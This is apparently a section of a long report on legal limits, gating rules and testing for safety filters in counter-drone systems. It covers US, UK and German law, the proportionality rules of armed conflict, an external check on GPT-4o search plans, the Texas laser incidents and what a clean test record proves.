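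The pilot's own experience is also evidence against relying on simple conditions. Off Lebanon in the 1980s, his controllers sent him to meet an unidentified aircraft that was closing quickly on his carrier, and authorised him to arm his missiles. It was a friendly Learjet that had strayed from its training area. "Unidentified", "approaching" and "close" were all true, but a requirement to try to identify the aircraft first saved it.

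### The United Kingdom and Germany

Britain's Police Act 1997 allows only police forces, prison services and certain other named bodies to use authorised equipment against drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The authorising officer must believe that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Defence personnel are not among the named bodies, so civilian police have to protect military bases from drones. The Armed Forces Bill, which the House of Commons passed in June 2026, would give defence personnel their own power to act against drones.

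To check the limits of that power, a filter needs coordinates, but official descriptions of where the power applies differ. The ministry's notes refer to offences against "defence property and activities". The UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* summary refers to offences at defence sites, and in a UK government press release the defence secretary spoke of drones near bases. A human reader can treat these as the same thing, but a drone hovering 300 m outside the fence could be inside one of these boundaries and outside another. None of them covers an ordinary stadium, where the decision stays with the police.

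Germany amended its Aviation Security Act in early 2026. Its armed forces could already use weapons against drones over their own sites, according to a paper from the research service of the Bundestag (2025), the lower house of parliament. When they were helping a federal state, however, they could not use weapons or other effectors, and the defence and interior ministers had to agree on the deployment. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), removed both restrictions. The defence ministry now decides alone at the state's request, and can delegate the decision to its officials. When helping a state, the forces may now use weapons or other effectors against a drone to prevent an especially grave accident.

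The Bundestag adopted the bill unchanged on 26 February, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The governing parties and the far-right AfD voted for it, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). Stemmler's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the states, let it through on 6 March.

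Software could check that the state made a request and that the ministry approved it. Deciding whether the drone is about to cause an especially grave accident requires both a forecast and a judgement of seriousness. The amendment also carries over an existing duty to choose the measure likely to do the least harm, and to avoid harm clearly out of proportion to the intended result.

The operators of a German stadium would normally turn to their state's police first, and police powers vary by state. Brandenburg gave its police an explicit power to use technical means against drones only in April 2026, through its *Gesetz zum Schutz vor unbemannten Fahrzeugsystemen* (2026). The same jammer could therefore need different stored rules on each side of a state border.

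In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court invalidated a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The ruling means that a filter's designers can't assume the option with the fewest expected deaths is always lawful. It doesn't settle the drone case, though, because a drone has no passengers and the people under it face a risk rather than almost certain death.

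### Armed conflict

Different rules apply in war. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. It binds the United Kingdom and Germany. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its central principles as customary law. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an enemy drone counts as an attack.

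Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A filter can help by checking the target against civilian flights and a list of protected sites. It can't determine whether a drone is a lawful target from its make, because the same quadcopter may carry medicine or grenades.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the attack unlawful.

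Forces must take precautions even when an attack is proportionate. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. A risk-scoring filter is most useful for these precautions because it can compare using a net with using a gun, or firing now with firing five seconds later, faster than any commander, and can recalculate until the moment of firing.

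There is some doubt about how far these rules protect people on the defender's own side. The Protocol's article on the scope of attacks mentions a country's own territory only where an enemy controls it. A state shooting down drones over its own capital therefore can't rely on the rules on attacks alone to determine its obligations. It also has duties to protect civilians under its control, and human rights law still applies.

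### Can a casualty threshold stand for proportionality?

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, so software can't check it with a limit on civilian deaths alone. Suppose a military filter clears any shot with fewer than 1 expected civilian death. It would clear a shot with 0.8 expected deaths at a cheap observation drone that has already sent its pictures home, though the military advantage is close to nothing. If a drone were about to destroy the radar guiding a city's air defences, the filter would block a shot to stop it with 1.5 expected deaths, though a reasonable commander could well find that harm acceptable.

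No other threshold fixes this, because the number measures one side of the balance and the two cases differ mainly on the other. At 0.5 the filter blocks both shots, and at 2 it clears both.

Giving each type of target its own threshold, with a higher one for drones attacking a radar, is better than using a single threshold. But it means somebody has judged proportionality in advance, for a typical radar in typical conditions. Shooting down the drone brings a smaller military advantage if the radar is already broken or a second one covers the same airspace. A death count also leaves out injuries and damage to homes, which the Protocol includes. A shot far below any threshold would still be unlawful if waiting three seconds would have spared the people underneath without weakening the defence.

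A number can still support the judgement. The US uses casualty limits to decide when to refer a strike to someone more senior, but these limits don't determine whether the strike is lawful. This is a sensible use of a threshold, as long as the people working under it don't come to see it as a permitted number of casualties.

Defenders of explicit numbers reasonably reply that words such as "excessive" are easy to fit to whatever happened, whereas a reviewer can test a recorded estimate. If a unit predicts 0.01 deaths per shot and kills five people in a hundred shots, its model or inputs deserve investigation, but without a recorded prediction the unit could explain each death as bad luck.

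Under the American police rule, an agency must report the threat, the system it used and any known effects within 48 hours of acting. It must also keep a record of the basis for the action for at least six years. But the required contents of the 48-hour report do not include how much harm the operator expected the response to cause, which a reviewer would need to judge proportionality. Storing the response-risk score, its inputs and the options the operator rejected would supply much of that information.

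The reply holds for the estimate of harm, which later events can prove wrong, but it is weaker for the weighing of that harm against the purpose of the action. No later event can show that a radar was worth 1.5 lives, and a precise figure can make that choice look like a measurement. The record should therefore include, next to the number, a sentence from the decision-maker on what the action was meant to achieve.

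### Three rules at the stadium

Suppose the stadium is in the United States and local police have a jammer. The signed plan runs from noon to 6 pm. At 3.20 pm the 1.1 kg drone is over the car park, 150 m from the stands, and the software suggests jamming it. Three of the legal limits can be written as true-or-false conditions.

The first concerns the operator and the effector:

$$R_1 = (c_e \in K_o) \land (e \in L_t)$$

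Here $c_e$ is the jammer's technology category, $K_o$ is the set of categories that the operator's valid certificate covers, $e$ is the jammer's model, and $L_t$ is the government's list of authorised systems at time $t$.

The second concerns time and place:

$$R_2 = (t_0 \le t \le t_1) \land (x \in G)$$

The plan runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, $x$ is the drone's position, and $G$ is the area that the police agreed with the FAA.

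The third concerns the radio signal:

$$R_3 = (F_e \subseteq F) \land (P_e \le P)$$

The jammer will transmit on the frequencies $F_e$ at power $P_e$, and the police have coordinated the frequencies $F$ up to power $P$.

The officer's certificate covers jammers, and the model is on the list. The time is within the plan, and the drone is inside the agreed area. The jammer will use only the 2.4 GHz band, at the agreed 10 watts. All three conditions are true. If the certificate database had failed to respond, $R_1$ would have been unknown instead of false, and the filter should show the operator that difference.

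The remaining question is whether the drone poses a credible threat. It is in restricted airspace and flying towards a crowd, which both count as signs of a credible threat under the rule, but a wedding photographer who has lost track of the drone would produce the same signs. Nobody has seen a payload or warned the pilot, and at 20 m/s the drone will reach the stands in 7.5 seconds. One trained officer might reasonably conclude that this is enough, while another might reasonably want two more seconds for the camera to get a clear view. The filter can display the signs, count down the time and show when the camera will be close enough, but under the rule the officer decides whether the threat is credible. If the officer concludes that it is not, jamming the drone is unlawful, even if all three conditions are true and the response-risk score is close to zero.

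## How do the separate scores become a clearance, a warning or a block?

Suppose the officer at the stadium decides that the drone is a credible threat. The filter has one response-risk score for people on the ground and another for aircraft, and all the legal conditions are met. It still needs a gating rule to combine these into a clearance, a warning or a block. A bad rule can clear a dangerous shot even when every score is right, and an overly strict one can leave an armed drone flying towards a crowd.

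### Cognition Envelopes

A detailed published scheme comes from drones that search for missing people. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, describe a check that sits outside an AI system and determines whether its plan may go ahead. They define it by five parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle d, e, M, s, G \rangle$$

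Here $d$ is the candidate decision, $e$ is the outside evidence available at the time, $M$ is an independent model that checks the decision against the evidence, $s$ is the resulting signal, and $G$ is the gating rule. At the stadium, $d$ might be "jam the drone now", $e$ the radar tracks and crowd count, $M$ the models of ground and air risk, and $s$ their scores. The model has to be independent because an AI system that reviews its own plan can repeat the mistake it made when forming the plan.

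*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits that apply whatever the mission software plans. A plan can respect all of those limits and still make no sense, such as one to search a hillside that the missing child could not have reached. The Cognition Envelope is meant to catch such plans.

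In the test system, a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of mittens on the ground. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the clue, rates its relevance and proposes areas to search next. The independent model, which contains no language model, estimates how likely the person is to be in each area, based on how far they could have walked since the last sighting and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. A separate check covers the time and battery power the plan would use.

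The gate uses two measures of the proposed area. One is its rank $r$, from 0 for the least likely area to 1 for the likeliest. The other is its score relative to the best area's:

$$\rho = \frac{q_{\text{proposed}}}{q_{\text{top}}}$$

where $q$ is an area's likelihood adjusted for its size. The gate accepts a plan if both $r$ and $\rho$ are high enough, sends it to a human if either passes a lower threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Rank alone can mislead. If the best area scores 0.4 and the runner-up 0.02, the runner-up ranks near the top, but its $\rho$ is only 0.05. All the thresholds loosen as the model becomes less certain where the person is.

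Three team members who had not built the system wrote ten search scenarios, half of them based on real searches. Varying the clue, the conditions and the time since the last sighting produced 350 tests. GPT-4o recognised 47 of 50 relevant clues and rejected all ten irrelevant ones, so the gate was needed more at the planning stage, where it checked 360 search plans. When the clue lay in the expected search area, the gate accepted 53% of the plans, sent 43% to a human and rejected 5%. When the clue lay far away, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a human and rejected 44%.

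The gate responds to implausible plans, but the study did not compare the plans with a known right answer, so the figures show how often the gate stepped in, not how often it should have. A mitten found far from the search area may be the best evidence that the search area is wrong. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues therefore repeated the checks after adding the clue to the independent model's evidence, and the gate accepted more plans in both groups. Adding the clue is sensible, but it makes the check somewhat less independent, because the model takes in a clue only if GPT-4o has rated it at least moderately relevant. If GPT-4o mistakes an old boot for the child's, the gate becomes more likely to approve a search around the boot.

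Counter-drone filters could use the same structure, and they have the same weak point. If the classifier's "hostile" label feeds into the filter's threat estimate, a false alarm makes the filter more likely to clear the shot.

The thresholds are poorly suited to counter-drone work. Because $\rho$ compares a plan with the best alternative, the best plan always scores 1. This does little harm in a search, but in a shootdown the least bad option would score 1 even if every available effector would drop the drone on the stands. A counter-drone gate therefore needs absolute limits. The thresholds also loosen under uncertainty. That is right for a search team, which should look in more places when it doesn't know where the person is, but in a shootdown it would clear riskier shots when the filter had the least information about the crowd.

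Time is another problem, because the stadium drone is 7.5 seconds from the stands. The AI pipeline took 12 seconds per clue on average, and the check took between 3 seconds for about 1 km² and a minute for about 66 km². Part of the check is building a terrain map, which a stadium could do before the match. But a search drone can continue its current task while a human reviews the plan, whereas the danger at the stadium grows during the review.

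### Vetoes, sums and priorities

Suppose a proposed shot has three risk scores out of 10: a 9 for people on the ground, a 1 for aircraft and a 1 for radio interference. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

With equal weights, the shot scores 3.7, which is below the threshold of 5, so it passes. The two low scores offset the very high one, and adding more low-scoring checks makes this worse. Two more scores of 1 would lower the average to 2.6. A veto on any response with a score of 8 or more would stop the shot.

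Raising the weight on ground risk only moves the problem to the other two risks. If ground risk has a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, the shot scores 5 and no longer passes. But a shot with a 9 for aircraft risk and a 1 for the other two now scores 3 and passes.

The scale causes part of the problem. If each step means roughly ten times the risk, as in SORA's ground-risk classes, the software should convert the scores into actual risks before averaging them. The average risk then corresponds to about 8.5 on the scale instead of 3.7, which would fail either test.

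By AeroVironment's account, its laser uses a pure veto, in which a "no" from any safety check prevents firing. One check covers whether the internal subsystems are working within safe limits, so a fault also counts as a "no". The company says the safety systems keep monitoring conditions and the laser can switch off within a fraction of a second. It reports more than 66 test events in four years and over a thousand drone targets engaged "without incident", but doesn't say how many safe shots the checks blocked.

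That figure matters because false blocks accumulate with the number of checks. If each of ten independent checks wrongly blocks 1% of safe shots, the system blocks almost 10% of them. None of the listed votes covers the danger of holding fire. A veto also ignores combinations of risks. Three scores of 7 pass a veto set at 8, though a response that is fairly dangerous in three ways may well be worse than one that is very dangerous in one. The weighted sum catches this case, so running both has some merit.

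Ordered priorities avoid weights. The filter first compares the responses by expected deaths on the ground, and compares the danger to aircraft only if they tie. Exact ties almost never happen, so the first priority would almost always decide the ranking. A net with 0.00015 expected deaths on the ground would rank above a jammer with 0.00016, even if the net were far more dangerous to a nearby helicopter.

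The obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can send the software round in circles. Suppose any difference below 0.001 counts as a tie, and the three options have these risks:

| Response | Expected deaths on the ground | Danger to aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor with a net | 0 | High |
| Jammer | 0.0008 | Medium |
| Laser, with clear sky behind the drone | 0.0016 | Low |

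The jammer ranks above the net because they tie on ground risk and the jammer is safer for aircraft. The laser ranks above the jammer for the same reason. But the net ranks above the laser because its ground risk is lower by enough to count. Whichever response the software picks, another ranks above it. Fixed bands, such as 0 to 0.001 and 0.001 to 0.01, prevent this cycle, but then a tiny difference at the edge of a band can determine the ranking.

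### The cost of doing nothing

Expected loss is the only one of the four rules that requires counting the harm from inaction. Like the proportionality comparison for local police, it adds up the expected deaths under each option, then selects the option with the lowest total. ACAS X works on the same principle.

Let $c$ be the expected deaths from the response itself, $N$ the number of people an attack would kill, and $f$ the share of those deaths that the response would prevent. Acting and waiting are equally bad when the chance that the drone is hostile is

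$$q^* = \frac{c}{fN}$$

Suppose an attack would kill 10 people and the response is certain to stop it. Over the stands, where the wreck causes 0.1 expected deaths, the break-even chance is 1%. Over the car park, where it causes 0.00015, the break-even chance is 0.0015%. Changing the assumptions within quite ordinary limits moves both figures a long way:

| Assumption | Break-even over the stands | Break-even over the car park |
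|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1% | 0.0015% |
| Attack would kill 1 person | 10% | 0.015% |
| Attack would kill 100 people | 0.1% | 0.00015% |
| Response prevents half the deaths | 2% | 0.003% |
| Wreck kills everyone it hits, instead of 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.015% |
| Wreck kills 1 in 100 of those it hits | 0.1% | 0.00015% |
| Weak attack, unreliable response, deadly wreck | Never worth acting | 0.3% |
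| Large attack, reliable response, mild wreck | 0.01% | 0.000015% |

In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm left about a 1% chance that the drone was hostile. Over the stands, that is exactly the break-even point under the original figures, so whether the filter should clear the shot depends on which row's figures one accepts. Over the car park, a 1% chance is enough to justify clearing the shot in every row.

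As in the proportionality comparison, a harmless drone over the car park gets almost no protection. One remedy is to add a cost $w$ for each wrongful shootdown, measured in deaths. The break-even chance becomes

$$q^* = \frac{c + w}{N + w}$$

if the response always works. With $w$ at 0.01, which means that 100 wrongful shootdowns count as much as one death, the car-park figure rises from 0.0015% to 0.1%. The figure for the stands only moves from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody can derive the right $w$ from physics, and an approving authority that uses expected loss should have to publish the value it chose.

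The options should also include waiting briefly and looking again. Suppose a two-second delay gives the camera a 90% chance of showing that a harmless drone is harmless, and the camera never makes a hostile drone look harmless. Firing after the delay is eight times as dangerous as firing at once, with 0.0012 expected deaths instead of 0.00015. If the drone is harmless, the officer fires only one time in ten after waiting, so the average is 0.00012 expected deaths, slightly less than from firing at once. If the drone is hostile, the officer always fires the later, more dangerous shot. Waiting is therefore safer for the people below as long as the chance that the drone is hostile is less than about 3%.

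Like the rest of these figures, this one assumes that an intercepted drone's charge does not go off when it lands. If half of the charges go off, and such an explosion in the stands kills 25 people, the limit drops from about 3% to 0.02%. Expected loss is the best of the four rules for comparing options, because people have to state such assumptions to use it. Reducing its result to a single green light is a bad idea because that would hide those assumptions.

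### Two early decision aids

Published designs for counter-drone decision aids are rare, and two of the earlier ones took quite different approaches. Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues (2018), in *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the whole decision as if-then rules. The software recommends an engagement only if the object sends no friendly military identification signal, appears to be man-made and unmanned, and has crossed a set boundary. It then picks an effector:

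| Effector | Drone's behaviour | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Closing faster than 100 mph, or changing course | Half a mile or more |
| Net | Closing slower than 100 mph, or holding its course | Under half a mile |
| Jammer | Closing slower than 100 mph, changing course and giving off radio signals | Under half a mile |

Each choice also requires a working effector and a "collateral damage" rating of GOOD. The rating is BAD if a friendly contact is within 500 yards, a neutral one is within 1,000 yards, or the areas where the weapon or debris might land are not clear. A BAD rating rules out the recommendation, but the operator still makes the final decision. Users can change the distances and speeds.

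The stadium drone is close and flying straight at 45 mph, so the rules select a net. A television helicopter hovering 800 m away would turn the check to BAD, even though a net fired from the ground could not reach it. The rules exclude the jammer because the drone is holding its course. The jammer might be safer, but the rules cannot prefer it for that reason, because they reduce response risk to pass or fail before they compare effectors.

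The debris check also relies on land-use data entered beforehand, so it would miss a crowd leaving through the car park. Bullard and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the operator to make the live assessment. They also suggest that a later version could replace the operator entirely to save time, which would remove the only live check on who is underneath.

The team's simulation tested five simple cases, and the logic behaved as planned. However, the logic treated random movement as a sign of a bird and dropped any such object from further processing, even though one of the attacks the team wanted to defend against was a drone imitating a bird's flight.

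The German ArGUS project, which ran from 2017 to 2020 under the research organisation Fraunhofer, left more of the weighing to people. According to Fraunhofer's *Defense against drones*, the system is meant to show what the drone could do next, which countermeasures might work, how likely each is to succeed, and what risk each would carry. According to Grasemann (2017), *Drohnen*, a set of slides by the project's coordinator, the software uses the situation, the threat, the possible developments and the legal rules to draw up a list of proposed measures, and evaluates them before the decision, but must not act automatically.

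The recommended measures are roughly ordered by threat. For a nuisance flight, they are legal restrictions, detection and finding the pilot. An illegal flight that endangers nobody can also justify "soft" measures, such as jamming, though these have risks of their own. Only a direct danger to people or property justifies fighting the drone by any means.

*Assistance system for the situation aware defense of danger* (Grasemann, 2019) describes a design that includes risk management and simulations of how an incident might unfold, and leaves every decision to a human. A display like this avoids the false precision of a single score, but the operator has to combine four or five uncertain numbers in a few seconds, which is what a gating rule is supposed to do.

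The published test results are mostly about detection. *Assistenzsystem zur situationsbewussten Abwehr von Gefahren durch UAS* (Harter, Wiegert and Geiser, 2021), a final report by the project partner Securiton, describes scenarios at an airport and a football stadium. In trials at Hahn airport, two radio antennas located a drone before it entered the 1,500 m no-fly zone. The project moved the final demonstration away from the airport, and Securiton's staff could not attend because of pandemic restrictions. The report does not measure the quality of the system's advice on countermeasures.

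### Uncertain, wrong and missing data

Neither design helps much with bad data. Bullard and colleagues assumed that every sensor worked, and a real filter can't.

Uncertainty about a score usually raises its average. If the expected deaths from a shot over the stands are equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1, the average is 0.37, nearly four times the middle value. A filter that uses expected loss should use the average. It should also repeat the comparison across the plausible range, and give a plain clearance or block only if the result is the same throughout. Otherwise it should issue a warning that names the assumption that changes the result. Designers are often tempted to be cautious about only one side of the comparison, for example by assuming the deadliest possible wreck and the mildest possible attack. Software that makes those assumptions will almost always advise doing nothing.

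Wrong positions are harder to handle, because the filter may be unable to detect the error. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, which kept apart by changing speed. An adversary falsified their satellite positions by up to 60 m along each axis of the map, always in a way that hid the danger. Two filters first calculated the most dangerous arrangement of drones that fit the data. For example, if two drones appeared to be 250 m apart along one axis, the true gap could be 130 m, because each position may be off by 60 m.

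The first filter uses that picture to check the action that a learned program has chosen, with the formula

$$h = \left(\lVert r \rVert^2 - D^2\right) + \alpha \, r \cdot v$$

where $r$ is the relative position of the two drones, $D$ is the required gap of 100 m, $v$ is their relative velocity and $\alpha$ sets how much the closing speed counts. It prefers actions that keep $h$ from falling too quickly. The second filter gives the worst-case picture to the learned program and lets the program choose the action. Checking the action made almost no difference, while correcting the input cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

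Part of the reason is that the choice of $\alpha$ can change whether the same situation counts as safe. For two drones 130 m apart and closing head-on at 40 m/s, setting $\alpha$ to 1 second gives an $h$ of 1,700, which counts as safe, while setting it to 2 seconds gives −3,500, which counts as unsafe. Zongo and Wei found that the first filter depended heavily on how they wrote the safety condition, but the second did not.

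Filters still need to check actions, because checking the output is the only protection when a program has not learned to avoid a hazard. Correcting the input worked because the program in that case had already learned to avoid other drones. Palmas's program for choosing targets never learned to avoid dropping debris on people, so a perfect crowd count would not change its suggestions.

A missing input should count as "unknown", as when the certificate database fails to respond. Suppose the camera that counts people in the car park fails near the end of the match, and there is a 10% chance that the crowd has begun to leave. Expected casualties from the shot would be 0.02 if the crowd is in the car park and 0.00015 if it isn't. The weighted average is about 0.0021, or 14 times the usual figure. A filter that kept the last camera reading would miss this increase. One that treated the missing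 count as a veto would block a shot that is still far safer than one over the stands.

Missing data about a drone can raise its threat score. Shoufan and Alkadi describe counter-drone technology as working on an "all-enemy basis", because without information from the drone traffic system it treats every drone it detects as a threat. A filter should not raise the score for a failed database query the way it would for a confirmed lack of permission.

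When a sensor fails completely, the filter's decision should depend on the effector. If the radar that tracks aircraft goes down, the filter should block a laser, because the beam could reach an airliner that nobody can see anymore. A net that reaches 30 m endangers only very low aircraft, which the security staff can probably see and hear, so a warning may be enough.

### Why blocking is not always safe

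The instinct to block whenever something is wrong comes partly from runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted program supervises a complicated one and steps in when it approaches a safety limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a supervisor on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The software blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit on altitude, g-force or location. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the software kept the aircraft within them in every test.

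This works because the aircraft has a safe backup manoeuvre. The software calculates the set of conditions from which that manoeuvre will succeed without breaking a limit, and keeps the aircraft inside that set. A counter-drone filter has no such manoeuvre. If it blocks the jammer, the drone keeps flying towards the stands at 20 m/s. It can't blend the suggested action with a safer one either, because a net is either fired or not. Blocking a suggested turn in air traffic control has the same drawback, since it leaves both aircraft on the paths that caused the alert.

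Singletary and colleagues also point out that overly conservative interventions can stop a system from doing its job. At the stadium, the harm from a block is fairly easy to estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the drone will kill 10 people, a block leads to 0.1 expected deaths, almost 700 times as many as the shot over the car park. Blocking is still right when the shot is unlawful or when the response could bring down an airliner, but a slow weather feed is a much weaker reason to block.

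The approving authority should therefore decide before the match how the filter treats each effector when each input fails. For instance, if the aircraft radar is down and the drone is over the car park, the filter could block the laser, offer the net with a warning, and send the stewards an instruction to keep that exit closed.

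## How are filters tested and approved before use?

An approving authority can set such rules sensibly only if it knows how often the filter is wrong. The best-known official test in the United States covered one laser weapon and came after two mistaken shots in Texas in February 2026.

### The two Texas incidents

The first shot from the counter-drone laser was near Fort Bliss, an army base at El Paso. Military units had let agents of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use the laser, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Paso Airspace Shutdown Is ‘Case Study’ in Complexity of Counter-Drone Ops*. On 11 February the FAA closed the airspace over the city. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*, cite anonymous sources who said that the Pentagon and the FAA were due to discuss the laser later that month,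 but the Pentagon wanted to go ahead sooner. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead attributed the closure to an incursion by drug-cartel drones, which he said the government had halted.

The FAA announced a ten-day closure, then lifted it after a few hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to change route. El Paso's mayor heard about the closure only after the alert went out.

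In DefenseScoop's account, the agents shot down Mylar balloons, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. Neither mentions a cartel drone coming down.

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles to the south-east, shot down a CBP drone with a laser. The FAA closed another, smaller area of airspace, and commercial flights continued. In a joint statement, the FAA, CBP and the Pentagon described the drone as "seemingly threatening" and said it was shot down far from populated areas and commercial flights.

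None of these reports mentions an AI recommendation. They also don't describe the crews' software in any detail, so AI may have helped detect or track the targets. But the incidents are not evidence of how well AI suggests a response or how people treat its suggestions.

They are better evidence about which mistakes a safety check for aircraft would miss.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Would an aircraft-safety check have caught it? |
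|---|---|---|
| Agents fired at balloons, by DefenseScoop's account | Identification | No, if there was no aircraft near the beam |
| Soldiers fired at a CBP drone | Identification and coordination | Probably not, because small drones generally don't broadcast ADS-B |
| CBP used the laser without coordinating with the FAA | Coordination | No, because the check looks for aircraft, not for the regulator's agreement |
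| The FAA closed a city's airspace without telling local officials first | Coordination | No |

Keeping the laser locked until the FAA confirmed the arrangements would have prevented the El Paso shot. Getting that confirmation and looking up the CBP drone in a shared flight database are both simple record checks. Identifying a balloon is harder and would probably have required a better camera view or more time.

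Conditions at the border also make this kind of mistake more likely. US officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, about 150 a day. Cartels fly drones there almost daily, so soldiers have more reason to suspect an unknown drone than police do at a football match.

An aircraft-safety check addresses a different danger. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a laser could blind an airliner's pilots and cause an accident. She also doubted that the border agents had enough training to use such a weapon. The FAA had good reason to worry about a laser near a busy airport, but no public account describes either shot coming close to an aircraft. The test that followed therefore addressed the FAA's main concern but largely did not address the two mistakes.

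### The White Sands test

On 7 and 8 March, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the FAA and about half a dozen other agencies tested the Army's AMP-HEL laser at White Sands Missile Range. AeroVironment had supplied two vehicles with 20 kW lasers to the AMP-HEL programme in December. Reuters linked the company's LOCUST laser to the El Paso shot, so the test was relevant to the equipment in Texas.

The test had two aims. The first was to measure what the laser does to an aircraft, which is why it was fired at the Boeing 767 fuselage. Besides the limits already mentioned, DefenseScoop could not establish whether the evaluators had examined all the other technology that keeps an airliner flying. The fuselage was also empty, so the shots could not directly show whether the laser would dazzle pilots. Evaluators could have put light sensors where the pilots sit, but DefenseScoop's accounts do not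 mention any such measurement.

The second aim was to show that the laser shuts itself off when an aircraft is in the way. On the second day, officials flew several aircraft behind simulated enemy drones while the laser tracked the drones. An ADS-B signal from an aircraft triggered the shutdown. Colonel Scott McLellan of the task force said the system stopped the operator from firing in several scenarios and at several ranges, with friendly, unknown and threat aircraft.

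This test suited a hard limit because the testers knew the right answer each time. It is weaker evidence about aircraft that broadcast nothing, such as military aircraft with ADS-B switched off and some gliders. McLellan's "unknown" aircraft may have included some of these, but he did not explain how the laser detected them. The test provides no evidence about response-risk scores, since the shutdown does not depend on one.

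The laser's shutdown when it detected an airliner heading for Albuquerque is in one way the most convincing result, because nobody had arranged it. But it happened only once, and the testers did not understand at the time why the laser had stopped. On a test range they could work it out afterwards. An officer at the stadium, with 7.5 seconds before the drone reaches the stands, would need to know the reason at once to decide whether to wait for an aircraft to pass or switch to another effector.

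The task force did not publish the results, so outsiders don't know how many passes the aircraft made, how close they came to the beam, or how often the laser shut down unnecessarily. The objectives the FAA had requested for the test did not include distinguishing a cartel's drone from a balloon. A task force spokesperson said the test met those objectives.

### The April agreement

On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon announced their safety agreement. According to the announcement, the laser poses no "undue risk" to passenger aircraft, which allows for some risk if it is judged tolerable. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, goes further in the same announcement, concluding that such systems "do not present an increased risk to the flying public". A two-day test can't show that there is no added risk.

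The agreement may also cover much more than the laser. A task force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that its framework would apply "from the start" to any counter-drone system used in the United States, but the tests behind it involved only a laser. Jammers and interceptor drones endanger aircraft in other ways and need their own tests. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework requires those tests.

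### What a clean record proves

AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, went further than the FAA, telling *60 Minutes* that the White Sands tests demonstrated that the laser "cannot and will not" harm a commercial airliner. Tests can't prove that harm is impossible, and simple statistics show how far short of proof they fall.

Suppose every engagement has the same chance $p$ of a dangerous failure, and one engagement has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through $n$ engagements without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

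$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Engagements without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A thousand engagements without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or one in roughly 330. The true rate may be far lower, but a thousand engagements are too few to establish that. A weapon that fails on average once in 500 engagements would get through 1,000 of them without a failure about 14% of the time.

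AeroVironment reports engaging more than a thousand drone targets "without incident" in more than 66 test events. If the engagements were independent and representative of real use, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate would be about 0.3%. They probably weren't fully independent, because engagements at the same event share the weather, range, crew and software version. If those shared conditions entirely determined the outcomes, the record would amount to about 66 trials and the limit would be 4.4%. The right limit is presumably between the two.

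Whether the engagements were representative matters more. An engagement with no aircraft nearby does not test the checks that protect aircraft. If an aircraft came near the line of fire in one engagement in 100, the record contains about ten relevant trials, and the limit for those checks is 26%. AeroVironment has not published the proportion of engagements in which this happened.

It's also unclear what the company would count as an incident. A laser that burns a balloon or a friendly drone has worked correctly if it hits where the operator aimed it. Under a narrow definition, both Texas shots could count as engagements without incident.

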